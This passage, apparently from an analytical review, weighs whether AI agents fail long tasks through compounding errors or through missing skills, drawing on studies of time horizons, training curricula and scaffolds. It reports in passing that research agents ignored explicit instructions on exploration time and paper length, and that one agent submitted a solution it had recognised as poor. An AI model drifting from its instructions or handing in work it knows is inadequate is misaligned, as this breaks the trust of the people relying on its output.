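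Success also fell more abruptly than compounding would predict. GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest robot tasks, but only 41%, 26% and 7% at the three longer levels. If each level added one more task as hard as the first, compounding alone would give about 86%, 79% and 74%. The drop resembles the kink that a missing skill would cause, but joining tasks together also changed them. In one failed run, the agent sent a gripper to pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first, a mistake that is impossible in a task with one cube.

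Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, which would be strong evidence for separate skills. However, they break failures down by kind of work and by model, not by length, so their breakdowns don't show this shift. They also classify three of their seven categories in advance as belonging mainly to long tasks: forgetting an instruction that is still in the context, building on earlier mistakes, and running out of memory. In the breakdown by model, these three can account for at most about 21% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 7% of Claude's. Planning errors are by far the largest category, and Wang and colleagues say these also occur on short tasks.

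The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with one expert was 0.84, so the judge may reproduce that person's reading of categories on which the experts differed. The paper is also inconsistent about its models, since one chart attributes the same numbers of failures to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

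### Reliability from minutes to hours

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a larger study, compares tasks by how long they take people. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks from each field in each of four bands of human time. With three attempts at each task on each of two scaffolds, there were 23,392 runs in total. On the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76% in the shortest band to 60%, 51% and 52% in the next three.

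Results differed a great deal between fields. The table gives the average share of each task that agents completed, weighted by the importance of its parts.

| Field | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 59% | 57% | 44% |
| Web research | 80% | 72% | 59% | 63% |
| Document processing | 74% | 69% | 66% | 71% |

Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while coding tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. This fits the emergent-competence hypothesis, as do METR's results on long videos. Someone who thinks long tasks need separate skills could reply that a task of eight tool calls is too small to need much project management, however long it takes a person.

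Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because one error tends to lead to another. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks. If a task that takes a person between half an hour and two hours is treated as four short ones in a row, the predicted success rate is 33%, but the model completed 22%. However, such a task takes a person at least six times as long as one in the shortest band, and treating it as six short tasks lowers the prediction to 19%. For DeepSeek V3, the same calculation predicts at most about 17% on tasks over two hours, but the model completed 80%. Whether success falls faster or slower than it would with independent errors therefore depends on how many short tasks count as one long task, and the study has no firm basis for choosing four.

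The study's figures on early failure are harder to explain by compounding errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task rose from 1% in the shortest band of tasks to 25% in the longest, and for DeepSeek V3 it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues see this as another sign that errors lead to more errors. But if the first part of a long task were as easy as the first part of a short one, agents should complete it about as often. So either long tasks are harder from the start or agents give up on them sooner. The test software may also have contributed, because it cut off runs that used too much text or kept repeating the same call.

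The study also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The detector measured how evenly each window of five tool calls was spread over different tools. The share of runs it flagged rose from 4% in the shortest band to 19% in the longest for DeepSeek V3, and from 4% to 13% for MiniMax M2.5. These increases are weak evidence that longer tasks bring a new kind of failure, because the detector is a poor guide to meltdowns. Its threshold of 1.711 bits requires at least four different tools in five calls, so it would flag an agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits the code and runs a test, but miss one stuck repeating a single command. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also completed more of the longest tasks, on average, than any other models, so the detector may mostly have picked up varied work.

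Models that perform equally well on short tasks but differ on long ones provide more useful evidence about the separate-skill hypothesis. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each completed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama completed 55% of the longest and Qwen 34%. Llama's lead came from web research and documents. On coding tasks longer than half an hour, both models succeeded about 12% of the time, whereas a better general skill for long work should have put Llama ahead in every field. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score of all on the shortest tasks, but on tasks over half an hour it completed 77% in coding and only 50% in web research. Weaknesses in particular fields explain these results better than a general inability to manage long tasks.

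### Good engineering, rejected papers

Two case studies give the best evidence so far of failures that go beyond ordinary slips. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of API credit and money for graphics processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS.

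The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for practical matters such as a bug in the scaffold. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

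The agents made mistakes in how they ran the projects. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on tests with small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both spent less than half their API budget and finished with hours to spare, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. They also ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length. Kirgis and colleagues list the main causes as poor judgment, poor awareness of resources, failure to backtrack, uncreative responses to criticism and drift from instructions. Ryan Greenblatt also describes poor judgment in agents.

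This list closely matches what the separate-skill hypothesis predicts. The failures don't seem specific to one model, because GPT-5.6 Sol, run with another scaffold on one of the questions, had nearly all of them too.

Part of the study comes close to testing whether shorter tasks would have exposed the same weaknesses. The main agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished document and a review form. In fifteen rounds the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. So the system could criticise a paper when that was the whole task, but the main agent responded to the criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, as it needed to.

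Two problems keep this from being a clear case of an ability that works in short tasks and fails in long ones. The subagent listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, so it was already poor at judging which faults mattered. And because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the subagent recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

As a short control task, an experimenter could show the model one small experiment with a negative result and ask whether it justifies giving up the hypothesis. If the answer is yes, the model's poor judgment has little to do with length. If the answer is no, but the model gives up the hypothesis on similar evidence during a six-day project, the long project requires something that the short task doesn't.

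The study is also small, with two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the failures reflect a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to give up an early belief.

### Finding the first cause

A failure on a long task can begin with an error that could equally have happened on a short one. For example, an agent with eight hours to analyse a company's sales might mistake weekly figures for daily ones in the first ten minutes. By the fifth hour it is planning its analysis around a trend that doesn't exist, and in the seventh it discovers the error, too late to start again. Someone who reads the transcript from the end will probably record bad time management, and someone who reads it from the middle will probably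 record a bad plan, although both problems began with the misreading.

Raters can also make the opposite mistake. An agent that never sets aside time for testing will eventually submit a program with a typing error. A rater who sees only the error will count it as a slip, although the agent would have caught it if its plan had included time for testing.

How a study defines its error categories can also determine its results. Wang and colleagues count any wrong action that an agent takes under a sound plan as a planning error, even if the action fails because of faulty syntax. A defender of emergent competence would call that a slip. In Wang and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, the model wrote out the whole sequence of moves in advance and the simulator carried it out. The model's only output was a plan, so it is not surprising that 95% of the failures were planning errors.

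By contrast, when Sinha and colleagues estimated self-conditioning in realistic tasks, the labels they counted included "inefficient plan", for plans that seemed long or illogical because of earlier errors. The same run could therefore count as poor planning in one study and as accumulated slips in another.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 runs in programming, command-line work and biology, which average 10 to 33 steps depending on the benchmark. It assumes that the failures that matter arise when one early error compounds across many later steps. That may well be true, but agents make plenty of small mistakes even in runs that succeed, so a rater who expects an early error can nearly always find one.

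A better way to identify a cause is to correct the suspected mistake and let the agent continue from that point several times. The experimenter also needs reruns from the same point without the correction, because an agent's behavior varies between runs. If the success rate is 10% without the correction and 60% with it, the mistake was a major cause of failure. If the rate stays at 10%, the result is harder to interpret, because a run with two fatal mistakes will still fail if only one is corrected.

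## Whether training on short tasks improves long ones

Another way to find out whether long tasks need their own skills is to change what a model practises and see which task lengths improve. If training on single steps raises an agent's step accuracy from 98% to 99% and long tasks require nothing else, its 50% horizon should rise from 34 steps to 69. When step accuracy rises from *p* to *p*′, success on a task of *n* steps should be multiplied by

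$$\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^{n}$$

In this example, success should rise from 82% to 90% on 10-step tasks and from 13% to 37% on 100-step tasks. If long tasks need a separate skill, the actual gain should fall further below this forecast as tasks get longer, and only practice on long tasks should close the gap. A gain that shrinks in percentage points is not enough to show this, because the agent would almost always fail a 1,000-step task both before and after training.

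### Reasoning training as evidence

Horizons grew faster after reasoning training spread in late 2024, which at first seems to favor emergent competence. Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers after extended thinking. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), developers first established reinforcement learning with checkable answers on maths and instruction following, and DeepSeek-R1 then scaled it up on maths and short pieces of code. If practice on such problems also made agents better at software tasks lasting hours, the long tasks presumably required few skills beyond those the short ones taught.

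A short problem can require a long solution. A model working on a maths problem may try one approach, find a contradiction, then go back and divide the problem differently. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites research that links successful self-improvement under reinforcement learning to checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Reasoning training may therefore teach planning and error repair directly. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable on problems they already knew how to solve, while poor planning still held them back on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that at least some of the gain came from better execution.

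*Cross-Benchmark Transfer* notes that developers have since also moved reinforcement learning to long software engineering tasks, so later models' longer horizons may come from training directly on long tasks.

Computing power grew over the same period. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding that training compute and time horizons had both been growing three- to fourfold a year. It also mentions Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computing power when they answer. The timing is uncertain too, because the post finds that growth in Epoch's capability index sped up in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1. One reader saw a different pattern in the 80% horizons, with little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise as reinforcement learning expanded, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Such a one-off rise could mean that models gained a missing skill or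 that their error rate fell once.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to take two copies of one base model, give reasoning training to only one, and test both on tasks of many lengths with the same scaffold and computing budget. Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removed self-conditioning, but they made a weaker comparison by switching thinking on and off in a finished model. Such a model has had reasoning training either way, and the switch also changes how much it computes per answer. Smaller experiments do start from identical models and change only the training.

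### Chains of school maths problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by linking questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. The model sees the whole chain at once and is rewarded only for its final answer.

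The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model, on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five. They tested it on chains of up to eight. They also trained one control model with the same amount of computing power, but only on single problems.

The table compares their results with forecasts based only on the change in step accuracy, treating one problem as one step. The full curriculum raised accuracy on single problems from 82.8% to 86.0%, and the control raised it to 86.8%. Each forecast multiplies the original model's success rate at that length by the formula above.

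| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only: forecast | Single problems only: observed | Full curriculum: forecast | Full curriculum: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 38.5% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 22.5% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 9.8% |

The model already solved most single problems, so training on them was forecast to improve its performance on chains only slightly. The actual gain was a little smaller, but with a forecast that small, the shortfall means little. Training on chains helped far more than better accuracy on single problems can explain, so the model must have learned something about chaining.

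Motwani and colleagues attribute this to skills such as tracking intermediate values. They write the chance of still being correct after problem *j* as

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

where *p* is the accuracy on single problems and σ*<sub>j</sub>* is the extra reliability needed at that depth. If every σ is 1, this is ordinary compounding. As evidence that σ is below 1, they note that the untrained model should have solved 69% of two-problem chains but solved only 35%.

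Dividing each success rate by the one before gives a rough chance of solving one more problem. For the untrained model, these chances are 42%, 57%, 33% and 53% from the second problem to the fifth. Adding a second problem lowers the success rate a great deal, but the later problems don't get steadily harder. The linked problems may also be harder than the originals, because their numbers come from earlier answers. Testing each later problem alone, with the correct number already filled in, would be fairer.

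The study's results suggest that training on shorter chains can improve σ at greater depths, contrary to an assumption in its mathematics. After the model trained on chains of no more than two problems, its success rate on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 6.3%, about two fifths of the gain from the full curriculum. After the full curriculum, which included no chain longer than five problems, the model solved 2.2% of eight-problem chains, up from none.

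### Why long practice alone can fail

A second control trained only on five-problem chains, and its success on them fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it needs some successes to learn from. At a 3.6% success rate, about three quarters of eight-attempt batches contain no correct answer. Motwani and colleagues show that, in their simplified model, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training begins at full length, but only polynomially if the length increases in stages.

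*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same difficulty with chains of four functions that transform strings of letters. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined functions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct method. So a model that fails after practicing only on long tasks may still be able to learn the skill they need, but may have succeeded too rarely to start learning it.

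A third control in *h1* trained on a random mix of chains from one to five problems, and its success on two-problem chains fell from 35% to 13%. Rare success can't explain the drop, because many of the chains were short enough to solve. The training may have been unstable, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing the curriculum with its controls.

### From one function to two

In *h1*, the model already had some ability to chain problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tried to control what the model knew beforehand. They wrote 25 functions that change strings, for example by removing vowels or reversing letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does on its own. They then trained separate copies of the model with reinforcement learning on single functions, nested pairs,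 or a mix of the two. They tested the copies on nested functions that hadn't appeared during reinforcement learning.

The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If errors were independent, it would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no triples. Including pairs in training raised success on triples from 5% to about 30% and on chains of four from 1% to 15%.

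When the copy trained on single functions failed on triples, it mostly ignored the nesting or misread its order. The copy trained on pairs never ignored the nesting, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong. Once the model could chain functions, its remaining failures looked much like those expected under emergent competence.

The model did lack a skill before the pair training, but a test with two functions could detect it. The first stage may have caused the problem, since it trained the model on about 116,000 examples with only one function each, perhaps teaching it to expect no more than one. The separate-skill hypothesis is about abilities that short tasks hardly test, and applying two functions to a word is a very short task.

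Yuan and colleagues found that the training also transferred to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model with the string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely. Yuan and colleagues describe the ability to compose as a meta-skill that helps a model make better use of what it already knows. But success with four numbers was only about 6%, so this is weak support for a meta-skill that would let an agent complete projects of any length.

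Reinforcement learning appears to do more than make a model give its best existing answers more often. If that were its only effect, the original model should catch up when given many attempts. But on five nested functions, the advantage of the model trained on single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model trained in an artificial symbol-rewriting system with known pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts.

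### When the starting skill is missing

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less encouraging result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols in place of numbers. They first trained two copies of the model on worked solutions, but included two-part problems in only one copy's examples. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The copy that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, even though it had the skills needed for each part.

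Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe their result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. The results may differ because Yuan's model began training on two-part tasks, which it could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy's began on tasks with at least three parts. If Krishnamurthy's model almost never solved these, it had almost no successes to learn from.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning on problems of two to five steps with the same training on problems of six to nine steps, and tested every model on the longer problems. Models that had seen only solutions that work backwards from the result solved 39% of problems with an unknown starting number before reinforcement learning, 26% after training on the shorter problems and 96% after training on the longer ones.

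These models already solved nearly all such problems at the short lengths, so the short practice could not teach them much. It therefore couldn't test whether a large gain in step accuracy would carry over to longer problems, which makes this weaker evidence for length-specific practice than it appears.

Training on short problems did help models that had learned both forward and backward solutions but often chose the wrong one. Their success rate on longer problems that only require carrying out the listed operations rose from 64% to 92%, mostly because they had learned on the short problems to work forwards.

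### Training on parts and training on wholes

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. The tasks used data structures such as lists. A single-operation task might insert one number into a list. A sequence task might insert one number, delete another and insert a third, with the reward based only on the final list. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on lengths of 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths of up to 30.

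Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while training on single operations did little for sequences. Even in the simplest condition, where every step was the same operation and the model had nothing to plan, single-operation training brought only marginal gains on sequences. The difference between the two kinds of training was larger when insertions alternated with deletions, and largest when the model had to build separate partial results and merge them. On the merging task, every model could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but the performance of the model trained only on those operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

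The comparison favors sequence training in one respect. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the sequence-trained model practised more operations because each sequence problem contains several. The extra practice can't explain the merging results, because all the models there were already good at the single operations.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot study of tool use. Training on requests that need one function call didn't generalise well to requests that need several, while training on several calls worked for both. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* also reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning on combined string functions became as accurate on single functions as a model trained on them directly. In maths, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models could master two skills separately and still usually fail problems that required both.

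Sequence training doesn't always carry over to longer sequences either. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on examples of 4-step workflows completed all 20 test workflows of that length, but only 5 of 20 with 8 steps and none of 20 with 16. A perfect score on 20 workflows is unlikely if the true success rate is much below 86%, and even at 86%, compounding errors alone would leave about 15 successes at 8 steps and 11 at 16. Versions of the model trained on 8-step and 16-step workflows completed 20 and 17 of 20 at those lengths, respectively.

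Those models' supervised training on examples may be part of the explanation. In Yuan's study, models trained to imitate successful solutions also failed to generalize beyond pairs. He and colleagues found that supervised training worked well at the lengths it covered but much worse at longer ones, while performance declined less with reinforcement learning. For example, a model that has only copied four-step workflows might have learned to stop after the fourth step.

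There is less evidence from more realistic work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer* reports a case in which short practice helped with longer work. Training on single-turn requests with several constraints helped most on multi-turn conversations, with a gain of 22.1 percentage points in remembering earlier instructions. In another study by the same group, training on long office tasks raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of long software tasks, from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software engineering. A general skill for long projects could explain this gain, but so could better tool use. A comparison with equally extensive training on short office tasks would help separate the two explanations.

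### Horizons as a measure of what training covered

On a data-coverage account, time horizons depend mainly on the range of situations in a model's training. A task is a collection of subtasks drawn from a large pool, and longer tasks contain more of them. An agent fails when it meets a subtask that it doesn't know how to do and can't work out on the spot. If a share *q* of the pool is beyond the agent, its 50% horizon is about 0.69/*q* subtasks. This is the same compounding formula as before, except that *q* now measures gaps in what the agent has learned instead of random slips.

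If *q* falls as a power of the amount of relevant data *D*, the horizon grows as a power of *D*:

$$H \propto D^{a}$$

Suppose *a* is one half, so that quadrupling the data doubles the horizon. If the data grow tenfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months. If they grow only fourfold a year, each doubling takes a year, and at 1.5-fold it takes almost three and a half years. Horizon growth would then slow because developers were running out of data, even if longer tasks posed no new kind of difficulty.

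The account fits METR's finding that an agent can succeed every time on some tasks of a given length and fail every time on others. It also explains why horizons differ so much between kinds of work, and it predicts that training on software tasks will do little for fields with different subtasks. It explains less well why extra thinking time helps, since that adds no training data. A defender could answer that thinking helps with borderline subtasks, where the model has the relevant knowledge but might not retrieve it without the extra time.

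He and colleagues' theory shows how gaps in coverage can look like a missing skill for long tasks. Let ε be a model's average error rate on single operations, weighted by how often each situation occurs in training. Under their assumptions, the chance of failing a task with *T* operations is at most

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq C_T\,\varepsilon$$

The coverage factor *C<sub>T</sub>* is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises over a whole correct run to how often it appears in training. It is never less than *T*. With a 1% error rate and 20 operations, perfectly matched training limits the chance of failure to 20%. If one situation appears in training a tenth as often as it would under perfect matching, the bound rises to 200%, which guarantees nothing.

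When coverage is poor, the bound leaves open that a model can fail the full task despite good scores on single operations, but it doesn't imply that it will. He and colleagues' merging tasks require decisions that never arise in single-operation training, so a model could score perfectly on every single operation and still fail the combined task.

Gaps in coverage, like the shortage of long training tasks, fit both hypotheses. The hypotheses differ over whether long projects draw on the same subtasks as short ones. If they do, covering more short tasks should lengthen horizons without any long practice, as emergent competence predicts. If some subtasks arise only in long projects, such as abandoning a plan after three days of work, no amount of short training will cover them, as the separate-skill hypothesis predicts.

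### Where this leaves the two hypotheses

The controlled experiments count against the strictest form of emergent competence. In *h1*, practice on chains helped far more than the gain in step accuracy would explain. Yuan's model got 90% of single functions right but solved almost no combinations of three. A supporter of separate skills can reasonably say that combining steps is an ability of its own.

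But the models learned much of their ability to chain steps from very short chains. Training on two linked maths problems, which take a person a few minutes at most, improved results on five, and training on pairs of functions improved results on chains of three and four. This favors a broader form of emergent competence, in which short tasks can teach chaining as long as they contain more than one step. The clearest exception is the result on four-step workflows, which comes from one small model trained by imitation.

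Both sides can explain why horizons grew faster after reasoning training, since that training may have reduced errors, taught planning or done both. The failures of short practice in *h1* and in Krishnamurthy's arithmetic are also compatible with both views, because the models had nearly mastered the short problems before that practice began. None of these chains required an agent to ration days of computing time or abandon a plan it had followed for a week. Transfer to such work would need a separate test, such as a randomised training study with agents.

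## How much scaffolds change results on long tasks

Researchers can test whether long tasks need separate skills by keeping the model fixed and changing its scaffold, for example by adding a plan, a memory file or a program that checks its work. This costs less than retraining the model. If long tasks need a separate skill that agents lack, a scaffold that supplies it should help far more on long tasks than on short ones. If agents fail long tasks because individual steps are unreliable, checking or repeating steps should help, and a supplied plan or memory should add little.

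Checking also helps long tasks more than short ones, because small gains in step accuracy compound. A larger gain on long tasks therefore doesn't support either hypothesis unless we know which aid produced it. The table compares two agents. The first is the invented agent from earlier, which gets through a day's ordinary steps 90% of the time but replans successfully only 20% of the time on tasks longer than a day. The second never needs to replan. One aid raises the replanning success rate to 90%, and the other catches nine in ten ordinary errors.

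| Task length | Skill missing, no aid | Skill missing, replanning supplied | Skill missing, errors caught | No skill missing, no aid | No skill missing, errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 95% | 95% | 99.5% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Two days | 16% | 73% | 20% | 81% | 98% |
| Four days | 13% | 59% | 19% | 66% | 96% |

Catching errors does little for the agent that can't replan, and help with replanning would do nothing for the agent that doesn't need it.

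### Two readings of a large gain

If giving an agent a plan triples its success rate on long tasks but doesn't change it on short ones, the agent must have lacked something that short tasks didn't test, as the separate-skill hypothesis predicts. But if a few lines of prompt were enough to produce the plan, the missing skill is trivial to provide and will soon stop limiting the length of tasks that agents can complete.

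It also matters who wrote the plan. An expert's plan may contain much of the solution. If the same model wrote the plan in a separate call, the model could already plan, and the scaffold only prompted it to.

In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a set of 50 circuit-design tasks, the effect of an aid depended heavily on its content. A reference circuit layout matched to the task raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 18.7 percentage points. For the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it mainly shortened the time to a solution. However, the layout supplies specialist knowledge, which a short exam could also test. General advice had much less effect. On 20 tasks, a handbook, a compact workflow and a decision tree for diagnosing failures each left DeepSeek's success rate after six hours within 3.3 points of its unaided rate.

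### Large software projects that agents can check themselves

The longest horizon estimates come from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt about software engineering (SWE). In the approach he describes, an agent writes a set of tests or benchmarks and then spends a very long time using them to improve its program. The agent still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but it can usually see the damage in the test results and try again. Several agents can write tests independently and improve them along the way, so a flawed test doesn't have to ruin the project.

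Greenblatt tentatively estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years. The estimate covers tasks that need few new ideas and assumes the agent may spend about as much on computing as a person would cost. He put the horizon at around 20 times METR's, whereas he had previously expected about four times.

For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but one closer to hours or days than months at 90%. This implies that success rates fall very slowly as tasks get longer. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would be about 13 times the 90% horizon. If the horizons were two work-years and two work-days, the ratio would be about 250. Tasks of the same length would then have to differ enormously in difficulty, which is consistent with Greenblatt's statement that his success rates mostly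 reflect differences between tasks rather than random failures.

These are one researcher's estimates, and he doesn't disclose some of the tasks. In his own trials, agents worked on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program came close to a large commercial product or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Time horizons are based on completed tasks, so months of progress on a project that takes years don't count as success on a task of that length.

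Greenblatt also helped the agents with planning. He spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue and which metrics to use, and later had to remind them of their priorities and nudge them to keep going. They tended to consider the work finished before attempting any serious improvement. He thinks they would benefit greatly from 15 minutes of human advice each day, because they make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

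Without a good way to make steady progress, the agents did far worse. On an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They had few good ideas, chose poorly among their ideas and divided their time badly. Greenblatt believes judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability.

The success of the test-writing loop supports emergent competence. An agent that repairs nearly all its errors can have a very long horizon, and each failing test gives it a short job to do. But a test suite also lists the work that remains and records what already works, so the agent relies on it for some of the planning and memory as well as the checking. The agents wrote many of the tests themselves, which suggests that they can provide much of this help without an expert.

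The gap on hard-to-check work is better evidence for a separate skill. When an agent can't use a test to find what to fix next, it has to judge which problem matters most, and agents do this badly. But short tasks can test judgment too. Greenblatt also sees a larger gap between tasks that agents can check and tasks that only their developers can check than between developer-checkable tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. So feedback during the work may matter more than how well defined success is, which again points towards error recovery.

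Greenblatt attributes most of the twentyfold difference from METR's horizons to the kind of task rather than the scaffold. He thinks scaffolds become important when a task would naturally fill at least a third of the model's context window. Whether a task reaches that threshold depends on how much text the work produces, and a task that takes a person an hour can produce more text than one that takes a day.

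### Swapping one working scaffold for another

METR normally uses two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe does more planning before each action, with one subagent advising on strategy, others proposing actions, and a third group rating the proposals. Because companies have put far more work into commercial coding scaffolds, some people suspected that METR's choice of scaffolds made its time-horizon estimates too low.

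METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested how much scaffolds change results on long tasks, using two models. It resampled the results many times and counted how often the commercial scaffold gave the longer time horizon.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | Resamples in which the commercial scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
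| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million in case the smaller budget had limited it, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Claude Code and Codex both prompt agents to keep to-do lists on long tasks, which should have helped if agents lacked only a written plan. In one run, the list may have done harm. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In another task, Opus 4.5 had a limited number of queries to a function and used most of them through a script that didn't print the results. A to-do list doesn't help an agent decide when to abandon the list or how to ration a limited resource.

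The comparison is weak evidence about very long tasks. It covers only two models and reports overall horizons, not success at each task length, so it could miss a scaffold that helps only on tasks longer than eight hours. Someone from METR confirmed the scaffold tests in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post critical of METR's benchmark, and agreed that the benchmark has too few long tasks.

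On other coding benchmarks, the choice of scaffold affects token use much more than success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under three scaffolds. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing scaffolds moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points but changed the tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Better checking may be the cause, but agents may also be more likely to reach a final test when their work is going well.

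Differences between scaffolds can shrink when agents have more time. In the circuit-design study, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate under five scaffolds ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours, but only from 80% to 86% after six. This comparison used one attempt per task, and the six-point gap is only three tasks out of 50.

More elaborate scaffolds can also make results worse. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated business for 500 days and try to finish with as much cash as possible. Claude Fable 5 did worse with Claude Code than with a minimal scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with Codex, because both took far fewer turns per simulated day. The models also did badly in a 50-day version, where every model tested finished with less cash than it started with. This suggests they were bad at running the business over any period, although 50 days may be too short to earn back early spending.

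### What retained reasoning did for GPT-6 Astra

The gaps are much larger when one scaffold keeps a model's earlier thinking and another discards it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and goals by acting, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI's products do. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning effort settings.

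| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra gained almost nothing from thinking harder when its earlier reasoning was available. Its success depended heavily on effort when that reasoning was missing, perhaps because it had to work out much of the game again at each turn.

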